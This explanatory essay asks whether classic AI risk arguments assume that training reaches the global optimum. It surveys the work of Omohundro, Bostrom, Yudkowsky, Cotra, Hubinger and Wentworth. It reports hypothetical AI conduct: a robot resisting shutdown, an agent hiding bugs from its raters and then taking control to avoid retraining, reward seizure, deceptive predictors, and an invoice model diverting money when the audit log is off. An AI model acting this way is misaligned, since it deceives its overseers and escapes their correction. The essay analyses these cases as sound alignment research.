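# Do Classic AI Risk Arguments Wrongly Assume That Training Reaches the Global Optimum?

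## What would it mean for training to reach the best solution?

Many well-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe start from the behavior that would score best on an objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Critics reply that nobody trains a neural network by finding that behavior. Developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a network in many small steps and can stop far from the best possible score.

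Whether that reply works depends a good deal on what "best" means, and people on both sides use the word for several different things.

### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. Given the pixels of a photograph, the formula might output a probability that the photograph shows a cat. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

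To improve the weights, developers need a measure of how bad the network's answers are, called the loss. The loss on a single example is small when the network's answer is close to the right one. The training loss is the average over all the training examples. For the kinds of loss that matter here, the training loss cannot fall below zero.

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures the loss as the height of a landscape at night. Each place on the map is one setting of the weights. You cannot see anything, but you have a ball, so you put it down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The mathematical counterpart of the ball's direction is the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Going against the gradient goes downhill:

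new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If the loss rises at a rate of 3 per unit of some weight, and the step size is 0.01, training lowers that weight by 0.03. All the other weights change at the same time, each by its own amount. The loss then drops by roughly the step size times the sum of the squared slopes. This is only an estimate because the slopes change as the weights move, and a step that is too long can increase the loss. UBC's *Optimization*, a set of university course notes, therefore advises trusting the gradient only locally and re-checking it regularly.

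Computing the slope over millions of examples for every step would take too much computation. SGD is "stochastic" because it instead estimates the slope from a small random batch, drawing a new one each time. The resulting noise is useful. Hanada imagines a set of dog photographs in which several huskies stand in snow. The landscape might then have a dip for the false rule "snow means dog". In a batch without those huskies, the dip is gone, so the weights can keep moving.

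People call this procedure local search because it never compares the current weights with very different ones. Comparing every possible setting is infeasible, since even a toy network with 1,000 weights, each allowed only two values, has about 10^301 settings.

### Two valleys, and why the picture may mislead

D2L's textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives an example of how local search can miss the lowest point of a curve. The example can be treated as a "network" with one weight, x, between −1 and 2, and a loss of x·cos(πx). (A real training loss would not dip below zero as this one does, but only the curve's shape matters.) The curve has a shallow valley with its floor near x = −0.27 and a deep one with its floor near x = 1.09, separated by a hill near x = 0.27.

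If the weight starts at x = 0 and the step size is 0.1, it moves to −0.10, then −0.19, then −0.24, and settles near −0.27. If it starts at 0.5 instead, it moves to 0.66, 0.89 and 1.08 and settles near 1.09. The second run reaches the global minimum, the lowest point on the whole curve. The first stops at a local minimum, which is lower only than the points close by. The gradient there is zero, so the update rule changes nothing and more steps would not help. About two in five of the possible starting points lead to this local minimum.

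Pictures like this one, which give the critics' reply much of its intuitive appeal, show only one weight. Landscapes with billions of directions are different in a way that is hard to visualize. On a line, a flat spot is nearly always the bottom of a valley or the top of a hill. With more directions, saddle points are also common. At a saddle point, such as the center of the surface x² − y², the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. A network is trapped only if the ground rises in every direction at once. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of that with 100 weights would be less than one in 10^30.

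The directions are not independent, as coin tosses are. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) starts from a more careful result about random surfaces by the physicists Bray and Dean. They found that flat spots far above the global minimum are almost all saddle points, and that true local minima lie at nearly the same height as the global one. Dauphin's group found the same pattern in the loss of a small network trained on shrunken images: the higher the loss at a flat spot, the larger the share of directions leading down. Saddle points still cause trouble, because the surface around them is often so level that training becomes very slow and seems to have reached a minimum.

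More recently, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the landscape of a large network as wide, connected valleys rather than separate ones. Paths of near-zero loss join the solutions that different training runs find. They cite a proof by Nguyen that, in networks with enough weights and with units built from straight-line pieces, all the settings with loss below any given level form one connected region. Such networks therefore can't have a walled-off shallow valley like the one at −0.27. Huang and Deng also warn that some of the older physics arguments rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for networks in practical use.

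Small networks can get stuck during training. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025), some starting points lead straight to zero loss, but a run from another drops to a loss of about 0.25 and stays there behind a barrier. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) show that simple two-layer networks also have local minima, and that extra weights make the global minima easier to reach. The two-valley curve therefore describes some small networks fairly well, but probably not large ones. It is not settled why local minima do so little damage in general, which *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) still calls "mysterious".

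### Four things "the optimum" can mean

So far "best" has meant the lowest training loss. In arguments about AI risk it often means something else, and a single example can show the alternatives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find the door in a maze. In every training maze the door happens to be red. We can add a stage to this example in which, before the agent earns any rewards, its developers train it to copy a human player's recorded moves in 10,000 mazes. The player was good but gave up on the longest mazes.

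Any network that predicts every recorded move achieves the lowest possible loss on the training examples. Even a huge lookup table could do this, though it might be useless in a maze that wasn't in the training data.

The lowest expected loss on all the data the system will encounter is a much stronger standard. A network that reached it would predict the player's moves as well as anything could in every maze it will face, including mazes with blue doors. Nobody can measure the expected loss directly, since most of those mazes do not exist yet. Developers lower the training loss and hope that the expected loss falls too.

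In the reward stage, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward, reaches the door in every maze that has a reachable door. A perfect copy of the human player earns less because it gives up where the player gave up. The best policy can also be one that the developers didn't anticipate. If the software mistakenly gives a point for each crossing of the threshold, the highest-scoring agent keeps stepping back and forth through the doorway.

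Last, the "best solution" could mean the option that scores highest by the trained agent's own goals. Suppose the agent learned the goal of reaching something red, which earned exactly as much reward in the training mazes as the goal of reaching the door. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the best plan by the agent's own standard ends at the chair and earns zero reward. This outcome requires only an agent that plans well and has learned the wrong goal, even if training didn't find the global optimum of anything.

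The first two optima can differ even when the search doesn't get stuck. D2L illustrates this by treating the two-valley curve as the expected loss and adding a ripple, 0.2·cos(5πx), to represent the random variation in a limited sample. The rippled curve represents the training loss. Its lowest point is at about x = 1.02, where the expected loss is −1.02. At x = 1.09 the training loss is higher, but the expected loss is lower, at −1.05. A search that found the exact global minimum of the training loss would therefore produce a worse network than one that stopped at 1.09.

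Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, have a name for the belief that training delivers a system that truly satisfies its objective: the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. In their definition, the trained network would have to reach the lowest expected loss of any function whatever, including functions that no network of its size can represent. They split the shortfall into three parts:

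expected loss of the trained network − lowest possible expected loss = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimization error occurs when the search ends somewhere other than the minimum of the training loss. Estimation error comes from having only a sample of the data, and approximation error comes from the limits of the network. In practice all three are present, so the assumption that training reaches the best solution is almost certainly false. Local search accounts only for optimization error, so even a perfect global search over the weights would leave the other two.

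Stopping short of the optimum can make a system better at its task, because optimization error can be negative. On the rippled curve, for example, a search that stopped at 1.09 would have an optimization error of about −0.03. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion hardly depends on this claim.

### Search over weights and search over plans

The maze agent with the red goal introduces a second search, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from confusing it with the first. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through a set of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training fits this definition because it searches over weights, and a route planner fits because it searches over routes. A bottle cap doesn't fit because, although it keeps water in very well,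 the person who designed it did all the searching.

A trained network can resemble the cap or the planner. Most image classifiers are like the cap, because training optimized them but they don't optimize anything themselves. A maze agent might also just follow habits, such as turning toward anything red, or it might work out where several routes lead and take the one that ends best. Its score on the training mazes may not be enough to tell which it does, because the difference lies in the computation inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). Each has its own objective, and the two can differ.

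SGD searches locally, changing the weights in small steps. But a planner trained by SGD can compare two plans that have nothing in common, so local search over weights does not imply local search over plans. How widely trained systems actually search when in use is a separate, empirical question.

### The charge, premise by premise

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for catastrophic risk as a series of numbered claims so that readers can see where it might fail. The critics' charge benefits from the same treatment:

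1. The classic arguments predict what a trained system will do by asking which option scores highest on an objective.
2. Developers train neural networks by SGD, a local search with no general guarantee of finding the highest-scoring option.
3. In practice, training ends far enough from the highest-scoring option that the trained system behaves differently.
4. The catastrophic behavior in the classic arguments appears only at the highest-scoring option or very close to it.
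5. So the classic arguments give little reason to expect catastrophe from networks trained this way.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premise 1, which describes what is often called argmax reasoning, is a claim about what people wrote, and it fits some arguments better than others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines one that it fits closely, in which Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent performs optimally in every situation it visited during training and ask whether it would resist being shut down in a new one. By contrast, Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which considers whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, separates arguments about the properties of the final model from arguments about the path SGD takes, which do not have to assume that the path ends at the global optimum.

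Premise 3 is incomplete until we specify the optimum. The premise is easy to believe for expected loss but doubtful for training loss, which large networks often reduce to zero or close to it. The maximum reward a policy could earn is a third possible optimum, and it differs from the other two because an agent learns only from the actions it has tried.

Premise 4 is the most important, and someone can accept the first three premises but reject it. Maier and colleagues more or less do so. They insist that training never fully satisfies its objective, and they count the shortfall as part of the danger because the system learns something different from what its developers intended, and optimizing harder for the wrong target eventually does harm.

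Some arguments for safety also need training to reach an optimum. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might show that a system is safe after training it through debates between AI models. The paper first claims that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy no longer help either side. It separately claims that this is most likely close to a global equilibrium, and lists SGD settling in a local minimum as one way for the whole case to fail. If training does settle in such a minimum, developers who rely on this kind of argument lose a reason to think their system is safe.

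## What did early AI risk writings assume about optimization?

Most of the early arguments are about how a machine would choose among plans if it already had a goal and was already very good at pursuing it. They rarely discuss how the machine was built or trained. The criticism that they assume training reaches the global optimum therefore doesn't apply to many of these texts, because we can infer little about a planner of unspecified origin from the fact that SGD searches locally over weights.

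The authors do assume a lot about optimization, but they assume different things.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made one of the first detailed arguments of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

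The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot wins no more games once it is unplugged, so plans in which it stays switched on score higher. It will therefore try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also resist being reprogrammed to play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess. Money buys chess books and tutors, and extra computers run chess algorithms, so the robot has a reason to rob banks and break into computers, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

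In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it consists of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The optimizer in the talk is a robot, and its options are all the actions it can think of, including changes to its own software and hardware.

Omohundro argues that self-improvement would lead such different machines to all become highly rational. His argument relies on a theorem from economics about expected utility, the average of a score for each outcome, weighted by how likely the outcome is. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes the expected value of some such score can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, burning fuel without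 ending up better off. Human competitors find only some of these flaws, but a machine that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove all of them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

In Omohundro's argument, the strong optimization comes from the machine modifying itself after any training is over. He expects a powerful system to come close to the best behavior possible "for its level of resources", which is much less than finding the best plan of all. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are already 10^20 sequences to compare. His chess robot only has to recognize that being unplugged would stop it from playing chess, which doesn't require finding the best plan. Later theorems about power-seeking are attempts to make the claim about "almost all" goals precise, and some of them assume an optimal agent.

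The claim that machines will get onto this path at all is weaker. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that a generic AI design could develop these drives, since each step makes it better at its goal, but they say further assumptions are needed to show that it very likely would. Humans are exploitable in theory, for example by sellers of extended warranties, but they don't lose their money over and over, so the pressure on them to become fully rational is weak. An AI about as hard to exploit as humans might face no more pressure. It might also judge the change too dangerous, because a strict maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and a machine that understands itself poorly could leave out something it values.

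They also point out that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. We therefore can't predict anything from calling a system a utility maximizer unless we also assume that its goals are fairly simple. They still think the argument is useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can use it to explain how their own system differs. This objection to Omohundro's assumptions about optimization is separate from the objection about SGD.

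### Getting exactly what you asked for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly separated planning ability from goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he then considers what happens when programmers give a very capable AI a goal that sounds harmless.

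John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI could tell jokes, but paralyzing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin is more efficient. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers. Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiation. The AI may fully understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

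This is pure argmax reasoning, where the options are everything a superintelligence more powerful than all its rivals could do. But the agent does the maximizing and the programmers supplied the goal, so SGD plays no part.

Stuart Russell put the idea in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

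We can test this with a small linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line formulas. Suppose an AI divides 10 units of water a day among a factory (F), some farms (A) and a river (R), and its objective is factory output, which rises in step with the factory's water:

maximize F, subject to F + A + R ≤ 10, with none of the three below zero

Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. The only solution is F = 10, so the farms and the river get nothing. The objective doesn't include them, but giving them any units would leave fewer for the factory.

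Now suppose the factory can use at most 6 units. The best score is then F = 6, whether the river gets none of the other 4 units, all of them or something in between. How much it gets depends on the software. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions, will give the river either 0 or 4. An interior-point method, which approaches the answer through the middle of that set, will typically give the river and the farms about 1.3 each and leave the rest unused.

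Russell is therefore right to say "often." Variables that the objective ignores reliably go to extremes when they compete with it for something scarce, but otherwise they may end up anywhere.

The first version of the example also counts against the critics' reply. A solver that stopped at 90% of the maximum would still leave at most 1 unit for the farms and the river together. A local search wouldn't help either, because in a linear program every local optimum is also a global one. From an even split, every small transfer of water to the factory raises the score until none is left to transfer. Real plans are not linear programs, but the example shows that a harmful result doesn't always require a global search or an exact optimum.

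In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky builds on Russell's point. He hypothesizes that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at a weird extreme. His example comes from Bill Hibbard, who proposed giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful agent would instead fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The faces are tiny for the same reason that the river runs dry: a fixed amount of matter makes more faces if each one is smaller.

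In Hibbard's proposal, training produces a smile recognizer, and a separate agent then searches for whatever the recognizer scores highest. The danger comes from the agent's search, so it would remain even if SGD had found only a fairly good recognizer. The danger might well be greater in that case, since the agent would have more of the recognizer's mistakes to exploit.

### Would a more modest goal help?

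In a separate discussion, Armstrong replies to Russell's claim that we can stop asking for the maximum. His example is an AI that builds widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the universe yields 10^60. An AI whose goal is to make as many as possible will choose the last option, but one whose goal is to make exactly 15 can run an efficient factory. If the variables in the objective only need to take ordinary values, the AI has much less reason to disturb everything else. For example, if our water manager needed only 4 units for the factory, it would have 6 to spare.

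Armstrong then shows how the problem can return when the world is uncertain. Suppose the AI's score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its average score is

−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)²

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets, with a standard deviation of 2, scores −4. One that has taken control of all its suppliers and reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 scores −0.01. The number of widgets is normal, but the AI now has a reason to make the variance abnormally low.

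Bostrom makes a similar argument about paperclips, summarized in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book. An agent that wants only ten paperclips can never be quite certain it has made ten, so checking again always has more value to it than doing nothing. One could tell the AI to stop at 95% certainty, but Bostrom replies that it might not reach 95% in a way humans would find sensible. Danaher is unsure what to make of these replies, because so much depends on how seriously one should take far-fetched possibilities.

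Yudkowsky's example is based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose workshop floods. Someone wants an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the AI's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Banning the AI from moving more than 50 kilograms doesn't help, because it can build other machines to move the rest. Suppose the designer instead makes the score 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The AI can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

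That agent has a modest goal but still maximizes the probability of achieving it. A satisficer in the proper sense settles for good enough, for example by accepting any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Yudkowsky answers that flooding the workshop passes this test too. If any step in the agent's thinking ranks plans by some other measure, such as how little disk space they use, that step might favor the flood. The agent might also find that the easiest acceptable plan is to build a second agent that does maximize.

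This argument is weaker than the one about maximizers, because it shows only that the satisficer's rule allows the flood, not that the satisficer is likely to choose it. If the agent considers simple, familiar plans first, it will probably stop at four buckets. Yudkowsky also thinks that edge instantiation is much less severe for less advanced agents, which may have only ordinary options available. Still, the argument is relevant to partial optimization, because a system that accepts good-enough results overall can contain one step that searches hard. Yudkowsky's thought experiment can't settle whether networks trained by SGD contain such a step.

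### Bostrom on reward

*Superintelligence* does discuss how an AI might get its goals. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, lists the methods Bostrom considers, including writing the values by hand, selecting among evolving programs, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a reward signal as it acts and learns to get more of it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is pessimistic about reinforcement learning. He argues that insofar as a reinforcement learning agent has a final goal, that goal is always to maximize future reward. Learning only improves the agent's estimates of which situations and actions lead to reward. Once the agent understands the world well enough, it may realize that it could seize control of the reward signal and hold it at the maximum, which is known as wireheading.

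Omohundro had considered the same danger and was less pessimistic. A chess robot might store its number of wins in a register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the register without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games. Omohundro therefore thinks the outcome depends on how the designers formulate the goal. Bostrom thinks reinforcement learning already gives the agent the first kind of goal, because the agent seeks reward.

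The charge comes closer to being right about this passage than about any other in the early texts. Bostrom infers what the trained agent will try to maximize from what the learning method is designed to maximize. Alex Turner criticizes this step in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and calls the passage nonsense. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require training to find the best possible policy. An agent that cared about reward would only have to discover that seizing the reward signal beats what it is doing now. The doubtful assumption is that the agent would care about reward at all.

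### When training enters the argument

By 2022 it was clear that the most capable AI systems would be large neural networks, so writers on risk had to say more about where an agent's goals would come from. Some denied that training gives a system the goal it was trained on.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect disaster. One is that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that keeps pursuing that loss function in new circumstances. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single measure, how many copies of their genes they passed on, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. Yudkowsky adds that many solutions do well in training, and that the first ones a real search with limited resources finds won't have the intended goal.

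Yudkowsky expects trouble because training is a limited search that stops at any solution that works. Critics accuse such arguments of assuming almost the opposite, that training reaches the global optimum.

Another item on the list does use argmax reasoning. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic mistakes, so an AI that perfectly learned and maximized the rewards they give would kill them. This looks like the kind of argument the critics have in mind, but it covers only one of two cases. If training instills its objective exactly, the flaws in the objective are fatal, and if it doesn't, the AI ends up with some other goal that nobody chose. A critic who shows that the first case is unrealistic still has to answer the second.

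Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the second case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Sucralose would have been hard to predict from the "objective" of getting enough energy, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences an AI ends up with to be at least as hard to predict from its training. They also suggest that two runs of the same training might produce different preferences.

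The book still relies on strong optimization, but at a later stage. Once the AI has strange preferences and is much more capable than humans, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what it would most like to do with the world's matter and energy. They answer that keeping humans alive and free is very unlikely to be the best use by the AI's own standards. Like Omohundro's robot example, this assumes that the AI chooses the plan it ranks highest. To dispute the earlier step, in which training produces the strange preferences, a critic has to argue that SGD shapes networks more reliably than the book allows. That is nearly the opposite of objecting that the book assumes training reaches the global optimum. The analogy with evolution is open to question on these grounds because developers, unlike natural selection, can choose their training data and inspect the results as they go.

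### Cotra's argument from what training rewards

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) fits the charge of assuming that training reaches the global optimum better than the other writings do. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks. Alex first learns to predict and to imitate people. Then human raters score its work, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The company takes only the basic safety measures needed to make a product that seems to behave well.

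The raters are not perfect. Suppose an honest report admitting a bug earns 7 points out of 10, and a report that hides the bug earns 9. Training then pushes Alex toward hiding bugs that raters won't find. If they catch Alex and score it low, it may learn either to be honest or to hide things more carefully. Cotra argues that, over many such cases, the best-scoring policy is to understand how the raters think and do whatever gets a high score from them, which Cotra calls playing the training game, and that complete honesty scores a little less. After deployment, when many copies of Alex are doing work that humans can't follow, the same policy might lead Alex to take control away from humans altogether, so that they can no longer lower its score or retrain it.

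Cotra's argument doesn't depend entirely on Alex wanting reward for its own sake. If Alex has learned other long-term goals, it could still behave as its trainers want during training and seize control later to pursue those goals.

This does not require training to find the global optimum over all policies. In the bug example, training only has to compare two kinds of report, and an ordinary local step will do that as long as Alex sometimes writes the dishonest kind. If Alex never writes one, no reward can reinforce it. Each small deception that does occur can move Alex toward the training game.

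Cotra's larger claim is easier to challenge, because it requires training to turn many separate tricks into one general policy of doing whatever scores best. Training could instead leave Alex mostly honest with a few bad habits. The general policy would score higher, which is a reason to think training pushes toward it, but not that training reaches it. Training also can't have rewarded a takeover, since by assumption none has happened yet, so the final step to a takeover depends on how Alex extends what it has learned to a situation unlike any it has seen.

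## Why was alignment defined by what a perfectly trained model would do?

Cotra's argument doesn't depend on training reaching the global optimum, but one definition in the literature explicitly refers to that optimum. Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its developers want. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, who led the work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed calling an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned.

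Hubinger was defining a property of objectives, and said at the time that practical training would basically never reach perfect loss. Without that context, a critic could easily take the definition for a clear example of assuming that training reaches the global optimum.

### What the perfect model is for

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in 2019 without mentioning an optimum. They defined the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended, and the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between that objective and the goal of a trained network that does its own searching. In the maze example, rewarding the agent every time it crosses the threshold is an outer alignment failure. If the reward is correct but the agent learns to seek red things, the failure is one of inner alignment.

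The outer gap is hard to pin down because an objective is a formula and an intention isn't. If the two had to match exactly, almost no formula would pass. Hubinger's solution was to look at the models that the formula ranks highest. For a loss L:

L is outer aligned at optimum if every model M with L(M) = min L is aligned

The word "every" matters because many models can tie for the lowest loss. If one of them is dangerous, nothing in the loss steers training away from it.

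The definition assumes perfect training to rule out other explanations for a bad result. Under that assumption, all three errors that Maier and colleagues list are zero, so anything still wrong with the model must come from the objective.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn by imitating human drivers. Many people roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop, and a perfect imitator would do the same. Better training would only make the imitation more exact, so the developers need a different objective. They can see this without knowing anything about SGD.

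Hubinger also cared about the optimum because training methods keep improving. An objective that is safe at the optimum won't be harmful if training eventually gets there, though Hubinger acknowledged that it can still be harmful before then.

The imitating car shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a hazard appears in one scene in 100,000, and human drivers always steer around it, but the network gives a 50% chance to steering around it and 50% to hitting it. With the usual loss for such predictions, this adds 0.69 to the network's loss on that scene, or about 0.000007 to its average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model can more than offset such an increase by predicting slightly better where people drive on wide, empty roads. A perfect imitator would avoid the hazard, but a network within 0.00001 of the lowest possible loss might hit it half the time. Hubinger's test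 therefore detects the rolling stops but not the collisions. Inferring that a nearly optimal network is safe because the optimum is safe would be the reverse of the mistake that critics see in the classic arguments.

### Which data are unlimited?

Hubinger explained "perfect training and infinite data" as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a model only ever encounters finitely many data points, so it could achieve this by memorizing the answers. Ngo assumed Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said no, because that condition is stronger than necessary and depends on hypothetical situations that are hard to define. Under Hubinger's definition, the model only has to give the best answer to each input it actually receives, including those it receives after training.

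This rules out a lookup table of the training answers, which would fail on the first new input. A table that also happened to cover all future inputs would still count as aligned. That seems odd, but such a table would never do anything wrong, and nobody could build it without knowing the future.

A harder question, raised in the comments on alignment researcher John Wentworth's post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), is where the data come from. If the unlimited data come from both training and deployment, the best model may depend on the mixture. Hubinger replied that in supervised learning it doesn't, because a model with perfect loss is right about every data point, however rare.

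Wentworth's counterexample was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, identical scans would turn up many times, some from patients with cancer and some from patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer. Suppose 20% of the patients with a particular scan have cancer in the training hospitals, and 60% do in the clinic where the system will be used. If 98% of the copies of that scan come from the training hospitals and the rest from the clinic, the best single prediction is 20.8%. If only 25% come from the training hospitals, it is 50%, which is still below the clinic's rate of 60%.

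Wentworth suggested evaluating the optimal model only on deployment data, and Hubinger had already said something similar about reinforcement learning. This fixes the definition, but it makes an objective's outer alignment depend on where people will use the model, which its developers may not know.

### Wentworth's argument

The post itself makes the more ambitious claim that if an objective is outer aligned, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization. Wentworth takes the optimal policy to be the one with the highest expected reward in the training environment. If training produces a harmful policy and that policy is optimal, then an optimal policy is harmful, so the objective was not outer aligned. If the harmful policy isn't optimal, training failed to optimize fully.

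The logic is fine, but it leads to surprising classifications of familiar examples. Contraception, one of Yudkowsky's examples from human evolution, would usually count as an inner failure, but Wentworth calls it an outer failure. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so wanting them didn't reduce how much they reproduced, and even perfect optimization for the ancestral environment would not have removed the desire. Masturbation counts as an inner failure because it was always possible and presumably a little wasteful. A model that behaves perfectly throughout training and turns on its developers afterward is also an outer failure.

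Ngo thought this made the distinction useless. Developers can't simulate every dangerous situation in advance, and in most plausible disasters the AI gains abilities it didn't have in training. Nearly every failure would then be an outer alignment failure, even though researchers had coined "inner alignment" for this kind of failure to generalize.

Hubinger objected that Wentworth had averaged over the wrong data. The average was supposed to include deployment, and a deceptive model has to misbehave on some input eventually, so it can't be optimal. On this reading, deception is always an inner alignment failure. Another commenter pointed out that a model could answer every input correctly while hacking the computer it ran on. Hubinger was willing to count such side effects as part of the model's output.

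Wentworth ended up with a revised claim that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. This is much less surprising, and Hubinger agreed that outer and inner alignment don't cover every way to fail.

Although the argument relies on perfect optimization, Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to achieve it. The post calls inner alignment conceptually easy because one "just" has to optimize fully, but potentially hard in practice because gradient descent can't do that. A learned optimizer might exploit the flaws in the search to preserve itself, much as some genes survive by biasing which copies a parent passes on.

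### One bad payment

Applying these definitions to one case makes it easier to see how far they differ. Suppose a company trains a model to pay invoices, with a reward of 1 when the money reaches the right account and 0 otherwise. The model handles a million training invoices perfectly. After deployment, an invoice arrives while the audit log is switched off, which never happened in training, and the model sends the money to an account it has opened for itself.

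The table includes two later definitions from *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) and one that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed in the comments on Wentworth's post.

| Definition | Verdict on the payment |
|---|---|
| Gap between goals (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Inner failure, if the model searches for plans that serve its own goal. Otherwise the term doesn't apply. |
| Optimal on all data, including deployment (Hubinger, 2020) | The objective passes, since an optimal model would have paid this invoice correctly too. The fault arose in training. |
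| Optimal in the training environment (Wentworth, original version) | Outer failure, because a model with a perfect training score did harm. |
| Good incentives in training, good behavior in deployment (Shah) | Inner failure, because only the second condition is violated. |
| Behavior in a new setting (Ngo) | Inner failure, because the behavior is competent, unwanted and would earn a low reward. If the model had merely misread the account number, it would be a failure of capability. |
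| Main cause (Ngo) | Inner failure, because the training rewards were correct and the model generalized badly from them. |

Now suppose that one of the million training invoices arrived with the log switched off, and the model stole that payment too. Its average reward is 0.999999 instead of 1. Under Wentworth's original definition, the theft now counts as a result of imperfect optimization rather than an outer failure, although the model is the same and will do the same things. Real systems never get exactly optimal scores, so a definition that depends on whether the score is exactly optimal is not much use for sorting their failures.

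Ngo's definitions don't need an optimum, but the further a new setting is from training, the less clear it is how the original reward function would apply. Ngo therefore prefers to ask whether different rewards in training would have prevented the behavior, and how different they would have had to be. The invoice model's rewards were already right, so the company should instead add training cases with the log switched off, or find out what goal the model has learned.

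### Would a perfect predictor be safe?

Large language models start out as predictors of text, so it matters whether prediction is an outer aligned objective. In 2020 Hubinger suspected that it wasn't, because an ideal predictor would consider every computer program that could explain its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some of those programs might describe worlds whose inhabitants realize that someone is using them to make predictions. The inhabitants could predict correctly for years and then give a false answer that served their own purposes.

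Others replied that such a predictor is not optimal by Hubinger's definition, because the false answer raises its loss and an optimal model has the lowest possible loss on every input it receives. If the danger is real, it is an inner alignment problem, since training can't distinguish this predictor from an honest one until it gives the false answer. I think the reply is correct.

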